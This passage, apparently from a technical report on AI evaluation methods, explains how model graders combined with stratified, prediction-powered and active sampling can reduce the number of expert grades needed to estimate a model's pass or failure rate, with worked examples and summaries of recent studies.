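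Grading with Sonnet cost $946 and replaced about 18 annotations, or roughly $51 for each, while grading with Haiku cost $79 and replaced about 10. Most of this spending added little precision. Divekar found that 3,000 model-graded queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. The formula for the effective sample size contains the factor N/(n + N), so a pool 100 times as large as the sample already provides 99% of the possible reduction in variance. At the same price per query, grading 3,000 queries with Sonnet would have cost about $47.

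At the other extreme, a recent model grader saved almost nothing in a test on chatbot preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose the better answer in 39,716 comparisons that people had already voted on. It agreed with the people 68% of the time. They then estimated how often one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, beat its opponents. In those 5,360 comparisons, GPT-5.2 agreed with the people more often, 72% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, so ρ² was 0.03.

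The agreement was high because GPT-4 won 76% of its comparisons. Always choosing GPT-4 would have matched the voters more often than GPT-5.2 did. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.2 chose GPT-4 in about 80% of comparisons and identified only about a third of GPT-4's losses. Xu and Sun repeated the estimate 1,000 times with 100 to 500 human votes. Tuned PPI was only marginally more precise than the votes alone, as expected with a ρ² of 0.03.

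Xu and Sun got a larger improvement by using only some of the grader's verdicts. They trained a classifier to predict, from the text of the question and the two answers, whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the voter, and ignored GPT-5.2's verdict where the classifier predicted disagreement. The estimates were more precise in every setting they tried. The limit above does not rule this out, because it applies to an evaluator who knows only the grade.

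For example, suppose half of the questions are on chemistry, where the grader agrees with experts 90% of the time, and half are on history, where it guesses at random. In each subject, half of the answers are good. Over all questions, agreement is 70% and ρ² is 0.16, so the saving is 16%. If the evaluator uses the grader only for chemistry, the saving doubles to 32%. But the evaluator has to know where the grader is reliable, which a classifier can learn only from answers that people have already graded.

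The table puts these results beside those of Hofer and colleagues, whose interval widths from the section on PPI convert to savings by squaring.

| Study | What people graded | Grader | Share of human grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | News summaries, answers to questions | Word-overlap and similarity scores | 7–13% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Summaries, answers to questions | Model grader, one tuned weight | 14–38% |
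| Gao and colleagues | Differences between translation systems | Best of 30 or more metrics | 9–19% |
| Divekar | Shopping search results | Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% |
| Xu and Sun | Chatbot answers | GPT-5.2 | about 3% |

None of these tasks needed the kind of expert who checks a proof or a treatment plan, so they are only a rough guide to savings in domains that do. The agreement figures below are more relevant, but the studies they come from did not measure savings directly.

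### How well graders match experts in hard domains

Medicine has the most data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used a model to grade medical text. Across 13 of them, the median correlation between model and expert grades was 0.69, with a range of 0.40 to 0.94. The corresponding ρ² is 0.48 at the median and ranges from 0.16 to 0.88. Evaluators therefore cannot plan around a single figure for medicine, and a grader's agreement with experts on one clinical task is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

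Two recent benchmarks grade medical answers against rubric items, which a physician or a model marks as met or not met. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the HealthBench medical test, reports a kappa of 0.69 to 0.70 between its main model grader and the reference labels over three runs. This implies a ρ² of about 0.48 or more. Two physicians who marked the same items had a kappa of only 0.51 with each other.

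Graders did worse on 52 cases that the Japanese test shares with the original English one. Their macro-F1 against the physicians was about 0.67, compared with 0.73 between physicians. The corresponding ρ² is at least 0.11, a quarter of the Japanese figure. One likely reason is that the English comparison used individual physicians' labels, which are noisier than a reference that settles their disagreements.

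*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared model graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions per group. GPT-5.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 with a group of mostly residents and 0.74 with a group of more senior physicians. A model trained for this grading task reached 0.84 and 0.81. Every grader agreed less with the senior group, so an evaluator who validates a grader on residents' grades may overestimate how much it will save when specialists do the grading.

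| Domain | Reported result | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 13 reviewed studies | Median correlation 0.69 | 0.48 (range 0.16–0.88) |
| Medicine, Japanese rubric items | Kappa 0.69–0.70 | at least 0.48 |
| Medicine, English rubric items | Macro-F1 0.67 | at least 0.11 |
| Medicine, Chinese rubric items, GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 0.74–0.78 | at least 0.23–0.31 |
| Medicine, Chinese rubric items, trained grader | Macro-F1 0.81–0.84 | at least 0.38–0.47 |
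| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 66% agreement | about 0.10 |
| Research replication (*PaperBench*) | F1 0.83 | cannot be converted |
| Proofs (First Proof) | No model grades | unknown |

The *GDPval* figure again assumes that every comparison has a winner and that neither side is favoured. The grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (71%), but under these assumptions it would save only a tenth of their work.

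The F1 of 0.83 in *PaperBench* is compatible with almost any saving. It implies a ρ² of 0.62 if the experts and the grader both pass 20% of requirements, but only 0.02 if both pass 80%. For proofs, the 39 First Proof verdicts would be enough for a rough first estimate of the saving if someone ran a model grader on the same proofs.

The rubric figures in the table describe single items, but an evaluator who samples whole answers needs the correlation between the model's and the experts' total scores. That correlation could be higher than the item figure, because random mistakes on 20 items partly cancel, or lower, if the grader is too generous with every item of a fluent but poor answer. The same applies to replications, where the evaluator samples papers rather than individual requirements. In both cases, the evaluator can add up the scores for each answer or paper first, then calculate ρ²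 from the totals.

### What happens as the graded models improve

As a model's true pass rate nears 100%, its expert grades vary less. The grader then has less variation to explain, so ρ² falls even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows this for the running example's grader, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. The last two columns give the number of expert grades needed for a margin of 5 points, with an unlimited pool.

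| True pass rate | Agreement | ρ² | Experts alone | With the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 0.44 | 369 | 207 |
| 80% | 87% | 0.38 | 246 | 153 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 0.28 | 139 | 101 |
| 95% | 89.25% | 0.17 | 73 | 61 |

The saving shrinks from 44% to 17% as agreement rises, so an evaluator who tracked only agreement would wrongly think the grader was becoming more useful. The number of expert grades needed falls in both columns because grades vary less when the pass rate is high. But a margin of 5 points is too wide for a 95% pass rate. A narrower margin needs more expert grades, and the grader would still save only 17% of them.

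At a 95% pass rate, this grader fails about 13% of answers, and only 28% of those are actually bad. Most of its fails are false alarms, so reducing them helps most. Raising the sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) from 0.90 to 0.98 would lift ρ² from 0.17 to 0.47. Raising the specificity (the share of bad answers it fails) from 0.75 to 0.95 is a much larger change but would lift ρ² only to 0.28. For weak models, catching bad answers matters more.

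It is less clear whether graders also make more mistakes on stronger models' answers, though there are reasons to expect it. The First Proof referees found that the errors in AI-written proofs came at the hardest step, while the routine work was careful. Chaganty and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic scores tracked human judgment better on bad outputs than on average or good ones. GPT-5.2's difficulty in recognising GPT-4's losses fits the same pattern. But the scores in the older research were word counts, and the chatbot votes came from the public, who may prefer a worse answer for reasons no grader could predict.

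Separating the two effects would require the same grader and the same panel of experts to assess successive generations of a model on the same questions, which none of these studies did. Graders also improve as evaluators replace them with newer models. Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to estimate ρ² again from new expert grades whenever the graded model or the grader changes. Planning with an outdated ρ² still gives a valid interval, but it may be wider than the evaluator needs.

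## Random and stratified spot-checks

PPI takes a random sample of expert grades and then uses the model grades to correct the estimate. An evaluator can also use the model grades before sampling, by sorting the answers into groups, called *strata*, according to their model grades and drawing a random sample from each group for the experts to grade. With a pass-or-fail grader, this saves as many expert grades as PPI does, and the final calculation is only a weighted average.

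### How to draw the sample

1. List every answer that the result should cover, with its model grade. An answer that is not on the list can never reach an expert, so refusals and crashed runs belong on it if the evaluator means to count them.
2. Divide the list into strata, using only information available for every answer before any expert grades it, such as the grader's verdict, its score or the topic. Each answer belongs to exactly one stratum.
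3. Decide how many answers experts will grade in each stratum.
4. Shuffle each stratum with a random number generator and take that many answers from the top.
5. Mix the chosen answers together and send them to the experts without the model grades.
6. Average the expert grades within each stratum, multiply each average by the stratum's share of the list, and add up the results.

With a single stratum, this procedure gives a *simple random sample*, like the 100 answers in the running example.

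Experts should not see the model's grades before giving their own, because they may lean towards those grades and make the model grader look more accurate than it is. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found signs of a similar effect in a study of job adverts. A reader's judgments of whether a job was remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though the difference was not conclusive.

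The weights matter when experts grade a larger share of one stratum than of another. For example, if they grade a larger share of the doubtful answers than of the rest, an unweighted average of their grades will make the model look worse than it is.

### Proportional allocation

The simplest way to divide n expert grades is to give each stratum the same share of the grades as it has of the answers. With W_h for the share of all answers that are in stratum h, the number of grades for that stratum is

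n_h = n × W_h

In the running example, the grader passed 649 of the 1,000 answers and failed 351, so the experts would grade 65 of its passes and 35 of its fails. If they again passed 84.4% of the first group and 16.7% of the second, the weighted average would be 60.6%, the same as the tuned PPI estimate. The two methods agree because both use the grader's verdicts to remove the same source of noise. A simple random sample of 100 might contain 60 or 70 of the grader's passes, which would move the experts' average down or up. The stratified sample always contains 65, so chance affects only which answers the experts see within each stratum.

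If S_h is the standard deviation of expert grades in stratum h (the square root of their variance), the variance of the estimate is the sum over strata of

W_h² × S_h² / n_h

With proportional allocation, the variance of the stratified estimate is the average variance within the strata, divided by n. In the example that average is 0.134, compared with a variance of 0.24 over all answers, so stratifying reduces the variance by 44%, the same as PPI.

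Proportional allocation is also safe. If the strata are unrelated to the experts' verdicts, the variance within them is about the same as over all answers, so the evaluator loses almost no precision. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by shuffling the automatic scores before forming the strata, which gave estimates about as precise as those with no strata.

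### Neyman allocation

If experts pass every answer in a stratum, one grade would tell the evaluator as much as fifty. Jerzy Neyman, who also described two-phase sampling, showed in 1934 how to take this into account. The most precise allocation gives each stratum a number of grades proportional to its size and to the standard deviation of its expert grades:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / (sum of W_j S_j over all strata)

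In the running example, this changes almost nothing. The standard deviations are 0.363 among the grader's passes and 0.373 among its fails, so the experts would grade 64 passes and 36 fails instead of 65 and 35, which lowers the variance by about 0.02%.

Neyman allocation rarely helps much with pass-or-fail grades, because their standard deviation is between 0.3 and 0.5 for any pass rate from 10% to 90%. It helps when the pass rate in a large stratum is close to 0% or 100%.

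Suppose a grader is confident that 70% of the answers are good, and experts would pass 98% of these. It is unsure about the other 30%, and experts would pass half of them. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5, so W_h S_h, each group's share of the answers times its standard deviation, is 0.098 for the confident group and 0.150 for the unsure one. The unsure group should therefore get 0.150/0.248, or about 60%, of the expert grades, twice its share of the answers.

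For each of the two cases, the table gives the variance per grade (the variance of the estimate multiplied by n) and the number of expert grades needed for a margin of 5 points, assuming an unlimited list of answers.

| Sampling | Running example: variance per grade | Running example: grades | Confident and unsure groups: variance per grade | Confident and unsure groups: grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
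| Simple random | 0.240 | 369 | 0.137 | 211 |
| Proportional | 0.134 | 207 | 0.089 | 137 |
| Neyman | 0.134 | 207 | 0.062 | 95 |

In the new case, Neyman allocation needs 31% fewer grades than proportional allocation. It also makes it essential to weight each group's pass rate by the group's share of the population, because most of the 95 grades come from the unsure group. The true pass rate is 83.6%, but an unweighted average of the grades would be about 69%.

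The numbers would be the same if the grader were also confident about some fails, as long as its confident passes and confident fails were separate strata and 98% of the verdicts in each were right.

### When the grader is confident and wrong

The evaluator does not know S_h before the experts start grading. The usual substitute is the grader's confidence, which can be badly misleading. If experts would pass only 80% of the confident group above instead of 98%, allocating 60% of the expert grades to the unsure group would make the variance 26% higher than with proportional allocation and 14% higher than with a simple random sample.

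Liu and colleagues observed errors of this kind in data where people had already graded every answer. The data were three sets of preference judgments and the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. The researchers divided each natural group in a dataset, such as a task category, into ten strata by automatic score and repeatedly sampled a quarter of the human grades. Allocating grades based on the automatic scores rather than proportionally reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

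In the best case, all the human grades within each of the five lowest strata were identical, so moving grades elsewhere did no harm. In the worst case, the rule cut the top stratum's share from 25 grades to five, even though the automatic scores there were misleading. They were almost 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers.

A compromise between the two allocations keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the risk. In the example, the midpoint sends 45% of the grades to the unsure group. This needs 24% fewer grades than proportional allocation if the grader's confidence is justified, and 3% more if experts pass only 80% of the confident group. Liu and colleagues got a similar effect by making the graders' probabilities less extreme, which reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases. Making them more extreme increased the error in 26.

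An evaluator could instead spend part of the budget on a pilot that measures the variation in each stratum. Liu and colleagues tried this with at least a fifth of the grades. When they averaged all the grades in each stratum, allocation based on the pilot was less accurate for all 19 systems than allocation based on the automatic scores. The 95% intervals also contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

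Part of the problem is that the pilot grades influence their own weight in the estimate. If the few pilot grades in a stratum happen to vary little, the evaluator collects few additional grades there, and the unrepresentative pilot grades largely determine that stratum's average. An evaluator who uses a pilot to set the allocation therefore needs an estimator designed for that purpose, and even then Liu and colleagues found that the usual intervals were too narrow.

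### Stratified PPI

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine strata with PPI. Like the score bands of Hofer and colleagues, each stratum gets its own tuned PPI estimate, with its own weight λ_h:

estimate = sum of W_h × [mean of Y over sample h + λ_h × (mean of f over pool h − mean of f over sample h)]

If the strata are the grader's pass and fail verdicts, every answer in a stratum has the same model grade, so the two means of f are equal and the formula reduces to the weighted average of expert grades. The correction can change the estimate only when model grades vary within a stratum, for example because the strata are topics or the grader gives scores.

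A grader might be 20 points too lenient on chemistry and 20 points too strict on history. If there are equally many questions on each, its mean error is zero, so PPI at full weight makes no correction on average, and the difference between the subjects adds 0.04 to the variance of the error (on a 0–1 scale). Stratified PPI removes this added variance by correcting each subject separately. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, show that when PPI has full weight, strata help if the grader's average error differs between them, even if the answers within a stratum vary in quality.

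Fisch and colleagues prove that, with proportional allocation and the same weight λ in every stratum, the large-sample variance of stratified PPI is no higher than that of ordinary PPI. In their simulations with two equal strata, the methods did equally well when the grader's bias and noise were the same in both strata. When either differed, stratified PPI was clearly better, and ordinary tuned PPI was barely more precise than the human grades alone.

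They also tested it on human judgments of AI-written summaries and question-answering, and on classifications of galaxy images. They formed ten strata from the automatic scores and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table gives the largest improvements they report over human grades alone, and the share of human grades each improvement saves.

| Data | Tuned PPI: narrower interval | Tuned PPI: grades saved | Stratified PPI: narrower interval | Stratified PPI: grades saved |
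|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries supported by the source | 10% | 19% | 20% | 36% |
| Answers supported by a cited document | 20% | 36% | 30% | 51% |
| Spiral galaxies | 25% | 44% | 35% | 58% |

Fisch and colleagues also say that 300 human grades of summaries, combined with automatic scores, gave about the same precision as 600 human grades alone. Doubling the effective number of grades in this way would make the interval 29% narrower, so the table's figure for summaries is more cautious than their claim. On the galaxies, allocating grades by the classifier's confidence accounted for about 10 percentage points of the reduction in interval width. It helped less on the language data.

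Martinon and colleagues tested stratified PPI on 568 conversations between users and AI agents, which experts had labelled safe or unsafe. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% of them unsafe, while the experts labelled 52.5% unsafe. The correlation between the grader's labels and the experts' was 0.59. With 100 expert labels, ordinary tuned PPI gave an effective sample size of 143, and stratified PPI, with the five application areas as strata, gave 157. Stratifying required no extra annotation because the benchmark already recorded each conversation's application area.

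### Whether to correct as well as stratify

Fisch and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPI and with human grades alone, but not with a plain weighted average across strata. Liu and colleagues made that comparison and found that, with the answers divided into ten strata by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. An evaluator would have to estimate that correction from the human grades, and doing so often cancelled the gain.

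The strata mattered more. Without them, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and between 1.5 and 3 times as high for most of the question-answering systems. Strata and PPI use the same information in the scores, so the PPI correction adds little once the sample is stratified. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten strata, proportional allocation, and a weighted average of the human grades.

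This is sensible advice for an evaluator who has not yet collected any expert grades. An evaluator who already has a random sample can no longer stratify the sampling, but can get nearly the same precision by using tuned PPI or by averaging the expert grades separately for each model grade.

Each stratum needs at least two expert grades, because one grade gives no measure of variation, and even two give a very poor one. In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, splitting each of four task groups into ten score bands made 40 strata, and with 100 grades, 30 of those strata got only two each. Using five bands per group gave a lower error. Martinon and colleagues suggest using the normal formula with at least 50 grades per stratum, and a bootstrap method with fewer. 100 expert grades are therefore enough to use the normal formula with two strata.

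Pass rates near 100% make estimates from small strata even less reliable. In the example with the confident group, that group gets about 37 of the 95 grades, and in nearly half of such studies the experts would find no failures in it. The formula would then treat that stratum's variance as zero and give a margin of about 3.9 points instead of 5.

### Auditing for rare failures

Evaluators sometimes use the grader to find and count a model's dangerous answers. Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers and the grader flags 200 as dangerous. Experts check all 200 and confirm 150. At least 1.5% of the answers are therefore dangerous, but the number of dangerous answers among the other 9,800 is unknown because experts haven't checked them.

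Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no method can avoid this problem. Two versions of the 10,000 answers could be identical in the flagged part, while every unflagged answer is good in one version and a failure in the other. An evaluator who checks only flagged answers sees the same data either way, so any limit they calculate has to allow for both. Here the failure rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%.

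The evaluator therefore also has experts grade 200 answers drawn at random from the unflagged 9,800, and they find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged answers is below 3/200, or 1.5%, with 95% confidence, which is at most about 147 answers. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/200), gives 146. The total is then between 150 and about 297 failures, for an overall failure rate of roughly 1.5% to 3%.

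The audit provides less information about the grader. The grader's flags are right 75% of the time, but it may have caught only 150 of 297 failures, or about half. To show that it missed fewer than 30, experts would have to check about 980 unflagged answers and find no failures, which would take 588 hours at 36 minutes per answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, with any valid method, ruling out m missed failures among N₀ unflagged answers requires experts to check a number of those answers proportional to N₀/m, even if they also check every flagged answer.

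An evaluator who only wants the failure rate doesn't need to check all 200 flagged answers. Checking 50 of them would give the number of real failures among the 200 to within about 21. The other 150 grades could go to unflagged answers, bringing the number of those checked to 350. If none of the 350 failed, the upper limit on missed failures would fall from 147 to 84. Checking every flagged answer makes sense if the evaluator also needs to find and fix the individual failures.

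Concentrating spot-checks on unflagged answers that the grader nearly flagged finds more failures if the grader's scores are informative, but it weakens the guarantee when experts find none. Suppose the grader nearly flagged 800 of 9,800 unflagged answers, and experts check 100 of those and 100 of the other 9,000. If all 200 are good, there could still be about 270 failures among the 9,000. If experts instead found no failures in a proportional sample of 200, there could be about 147 in the whole unflagged group.

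Each unflagged answer in the sample represents 49 answers, counting itself, so a single failure raises the estimated number of failures from 150 to 199. A second expert should check any failure found among these answers, because one mistaken verdict would change the estimate by about a third. If the evaluator rewrites the grader's instructions to catch such failures, they need a new sample to test the new version, because they used the old one to write it.

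Checking only the flagged items can be misleading, as Farahat's study shows. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. Its false-positive rate was below 1%, so a check of the adverts it marked as remote would have found almost no mistakes. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, typically those that mentioned remote work only once in a long advert. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it caught, so the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by almost 40%.

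Random spot-checks are also inefficient for large-scale content moderation, because violations are rare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that these should include the share of violations caught as well as the share of removals that were correct. Facebook has reported that about 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech, so a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about two examples. Wei and colleagues show in simulations that stratifying posts by a classifier's scores greatly reduces the labeling needed for the estimate.

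Small audits are common in research on model graders too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports an upper limit of about 10% on the rate of errors its graders missed. By the rule of three, that corresponds to finding no errors in about 30 checked answers. If the graders passed thousands of answers, hundreds of errors could have gone undetected.

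## Choosing answers for experts one at a time

In a stratified sample, every answer in a stratum has the same chance of going to an expert. An evaluator can instead give each answer its own sampling probability and revise the probabilities as grades come in. The two main versions of this idea are *active testing*, which favours answers that the tested model probably got wrong, and *active statistical inference*, which favours answers that the model grader probably graded incorrectly.

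### Active testing

Active testing estimates a model's average *loss*, which measures how wrong its answers are. With pass-or-fail grades, the loss is 1 if experts fail an answer and 0 if they pass it, so the average loss is the failure rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers in *Active Testing* (2021).

1. A cheap *surrogate* model predicts the loss on every answer that has no expert grade yet.
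2. A computer draws one of these answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted losses, and records the probability of the answer it drew.
3. An expert grades that answer.
4. The evaluator updates the surrogate with the new grade and returns to step 1 until the budget runs out.

A plain average of these grades would make the model look worse than it is, because the method looks for failures. To remove the bias, Kossen and colleagues use an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which gives each graded answer a weight. If there are T answers in all, experts grade n of them, and q is the probability of the answer in the m-th draw, then

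estimate = (1/n) × sum of (weight × loss)

weight = 1 + (T − n)/(T − m) × (1/((T − m + 1) × q) − 1)

At the m-th draw, T − m + 1 answers remain, so a uniformly random draw would pick each with probability 1/(T − m + 1). An answer drawn with a higher probability gets a weight below 1, and one drawn with a lower probability gets a weight above 1. If all draws are uniformly random, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average. The factor (T − n)/(T − m) accounts for experts never grading the same answer twice.

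For example, suppose experts can grade two of four answers, A to D. The surrogate estimates their chances of failing at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. These add up to 100%, so they can be used as the probabilities for the first draw. For the second draw, the computer rescales the remaining three to add up to 100%. Only A actually fails, so the true failure rate is 25%. If A is drawn first, its weight is 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.6) − 1) = 0.611. The other graded answer passes, so its loss is zero and the estimate is 0.611/2, or 30.6%.

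| Draws | Chance | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then any other | 60.0% | 30.6% |
| B first, then A | 15.0% | 22.2% |
| C or D first, then A | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| A not drawn | 11.7% | 0% |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 25%. The plain average of the two grades would be 50% whenever A is in the sample, which happens 88% of the time, so it would average 44%. Two purely random draws would also give 25% on average, but with a standard error of 25 points, compared with 9.6 points for LURE.

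The surrogate happened to be right about A. If C were the bad answer instead, the LURE estimate would still average 25%, but its standard error would be 42 points and a single estimate could be as high as 150%. A poor surrogate therefore leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it much noisier than an estimate from a random sample.

Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate unless computing power is very limited, because the surrogate's predictions would always match the tested model's. They suggest combining several models, choosing a surrogate of a different type, and retraining it on the new grades.

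Active testing is less useful for pass-or-fail grades than the four-answer example suggests. In the running example, experts failed 15.6% of the answers that the grader passed and 83.3% of those it failed. Sampling in proportion to these rates would use 75 of 100 expert grades on answers the grader failed. But each failure found among the grader's passes would then count 5.3 times as much as one found among its fails, and the noise from those few failures cancels the gain. The variance per grade is 0.24, the same as for a random sample.

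This happens with any surrogate whose predicted failure rates are correct, as long as experts grade only a small part of a long list. For pass-or-fail grades, the best probabilities for choosing answers are proportional to the square root of the failure rate. In the running example, these probabilities reduce the variance by 26%, to 0.178, while tuned PPI reduces it by 44% with the same grader and an ordinary random sample.

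Active testing helps more when the loss can take a range of values. Experiments that apply it to classifiers often use the *logarithmic loss*, which depends on the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so a few items can dominate the average, and finding them is worthwhile. An expert's pass/fail grade of a free-text answer doesn't provide this kind of loss.

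### Filling in the missing grades

LURE uses the surrogate only to choose answers. *Active surrogate estimation* also uses it to compute the estimate. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) have the surrogate predict the loss on every answer in the list, and average the predictions. The expert grades are used only to train the surrogate.

They give two main reasons for preferring this to LURE. A LURE weight depends on the surrogate at the time of the draw, so bad weights from the first few draws stay in the estimate after the surrogate has improved. LURE also has to choose answers at random with known probabilities, while a surrogate estimator can take the most informative answer each time. Their selection rule, XWED, picks answers where plausible versions of the surrogate disagree about the right label and where the label matters most for the loss. On image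 classification, the method consistently beat LURE and the other methods they tested.

The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the surrogate's errors. The recalibrated average in the running example is a very simple surrogate estimate that replaces each model grade with the experts' pass rate for that grade. It is reliable because it uses a random sample and only two averages. A neural network trained on answers chosen for their difficulty has neither safeguard, and the evaluator cannot calculate a trustworthy confidence interval from its predictions alone.

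### Active statistical inference

Active statistical inference uses the model grades in the estimate, as PPI does, but lets the sampling probability vary between answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each answer a probability π of going to an expert, and a computer decides each case with a random number. With Y for the expert grade and f for the model grade, the estimate is the average of the following quantity over all T answers:

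f + (Y − f)/π if an expert grades the answer, and f if not

An answer with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 answers like it, so the formula multiplies the grader's error on it by 20. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased for any grader and any probabilities above zero. When every answer has the same probability, the method is essentially PPI at full weight. To get the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the T quantities by √T and multiplies by 1.96.

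The variance of the estimate is

(1/T) × (Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))

The evaluator can control only π, and the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the grader's typical error on answers of that kind, measured as the square root of the expected value of (Y − f)². If f is the grader's accurate probability that the answer is good, the typical error is √(f(1 − f)). This is the standard deviation in Neyman's rule, so the method amounts to Neyman allocation with a separate stratum for each answer.

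The table shows where 100 expert grades would go in a new example with 1,000 answers. The grader gives accurate probabilities, and the numbers are rounded. In the active testing column, the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to its expected loss.

| Chance that the answer is good | Answers | Random sample | Active testing | Active statistical inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 40 | 2 | 16 |
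| 90% | 300 | 30 | 13 | 36 |
| 50% | 200 | 20 | 44 | 40 |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 41 | 9 |

The two methods differ most on the 100 answers that are almost certainly bad. Active testing assigns 41 expert grades to them because the tested model's loss is largest there. Active statistical inference assigns only 9, because these answers already have failing model grades and experts would rarely disagree. Both methods sample heavily from the answers that are about equally likely to be good or bad.

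With a long list of such answers, a margin of 5 points takes 271 expert grades from a random sample without the model grader, 132 with PPI, and 97 with active statistical inference, about a quarter fewer than with PPI. Active testing would also take 271.

Zrnic and Candès report that their method can need over 80% fewer labels than random sampling without a model. Their data came from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, so this figure is weak evidence about graded text. The 80% also includes the saving from PPI itself.

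**Sequential and one-off selection.** The evaluator can choose all the answers at once or update the grader and the probabilities after each grade. Updating uses more information but is awkward when experts work in parallel, as the First Proof referees did. For one-off selection, *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) compares separate random decisions for each answer with repeated draws from the whole list. Separate decisions gave lower error in theory and in experiments, partly because they let an evaluator include an important answer with certainty.

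Deciding separately whether to send each answer to an expert also makes the number of expert grades random. In the example above, it would be 100 on average but could easily be 82 or 118. At 36 minutes per grade, that is about 11 hours more or less, so an evaluator with a strict limit should aim for an average below that limit.

### When the grader's probabilities are wrong

In the last example, an answer with a 99% chance of being good has a 4% chance of going to an expert. If the expert fails such an answer, the formula subtracts 25 from the total over 1,000 answers, which lowers the estimated pass rate by 2.5 points. These large drops should be very rare, but they will happen often if the grader is overconfident.

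The table shows how many expert grades are needed for a margin of 5 points, both when the grader's probabilities are accurate and when experts would pass only 90% of the answers the grader rates at 99%. In the last row, each answer's chance of being chosen is the average of its chances under active sampling and random sampling.

| Method | Probabilities accurate | Top group overrated |
|---|---|---|
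| Experts alone, random sample | 271 | 299 |
| PPI, random sample | 132 | 186 |
| Active statistical inference | 97 | 234 |
| Half active, half random | 106 | 184 |

The half-and-half mixture needs nine more grades when the grader's confidence is justified and 50 fewer when it is not. Zrnic and Candès use it by default when they choose answers sequentially, and tune the proportions when they have earlier labelled data. Yilmaz and colleagues instead protect against overconfidence by moving every probability a tenth of the way towards 50%, so that 99% becomes 94%.

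Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose how to mix active and random sampling. Their method estimates the grader's errors from an initial set of labels, then picks the mixture with the lowest variance, allowing for some mistakes in those estimates. They tested it on a Pew survey about approval of US presidential candidates, using a predictor trained on little data. Ordinary active sampling gave a smaller effective sample size than random sampling, while the mixture gave a larger one than either.

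They also reused GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence on three text tasks: the political bias of articles, the politeness of requests and misinformation in headlines. Ordinary active sampling often gave wide intervals because GPT-4o was often overconfident, which gave some answers tiny sampling probabilities. The mixture was essentially never worse than either alternative.

Mixing in random sampling may have another advantage. For pass-or-fail predictions, Zrnic and Candès sample answers in proportion to the predictor's chance of error, although by their own variance formula the best rule is proportional to the square root of that chance. Under their rule, an expert sees an answer with a 1% chance of error one fiftieth as often as one with a 50% chance, but the ideal ratio is about one seventh. If the predictor's probabilities are accurate, their rule without mixing is exactly as precise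 as random sampling, for the same reason that active testing gains nothing on such grades. Li and colleagues found that the best way to mix the two rules was to multiply powers of their sampling probabilities. With equal powers, this gives the square-root rule.

Newer models' stated confidence is not necessarily more reliable. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how 100 people would label each of 3,113 pairs of sentences. Its average stated confidence was above 90 out of 100, but its predictions were about three times as far off as random variation among the labellers would explain, and its confidence was unrelated to its error. In another test, the model predicted dice rolls. Its average confidence was 91 when it knew nothing about a die and 0.4 when it knew only that the die was weighted, though its error was about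 the same in both cases.

Lail instead estimated from existing labels how far to trust the model on each item, and separated the model's own uncertainty from disagreement among people. Choosing items by the model's own uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, although choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The work comes from an AI evaluation company, used labels from crowd workers, and aimed to predict the spread of opinion on each item. But an evaluator who wants an average pass rate should not skip answers on which experts disagree, because every gap between Y and f adds to the variance, whatever its cause.

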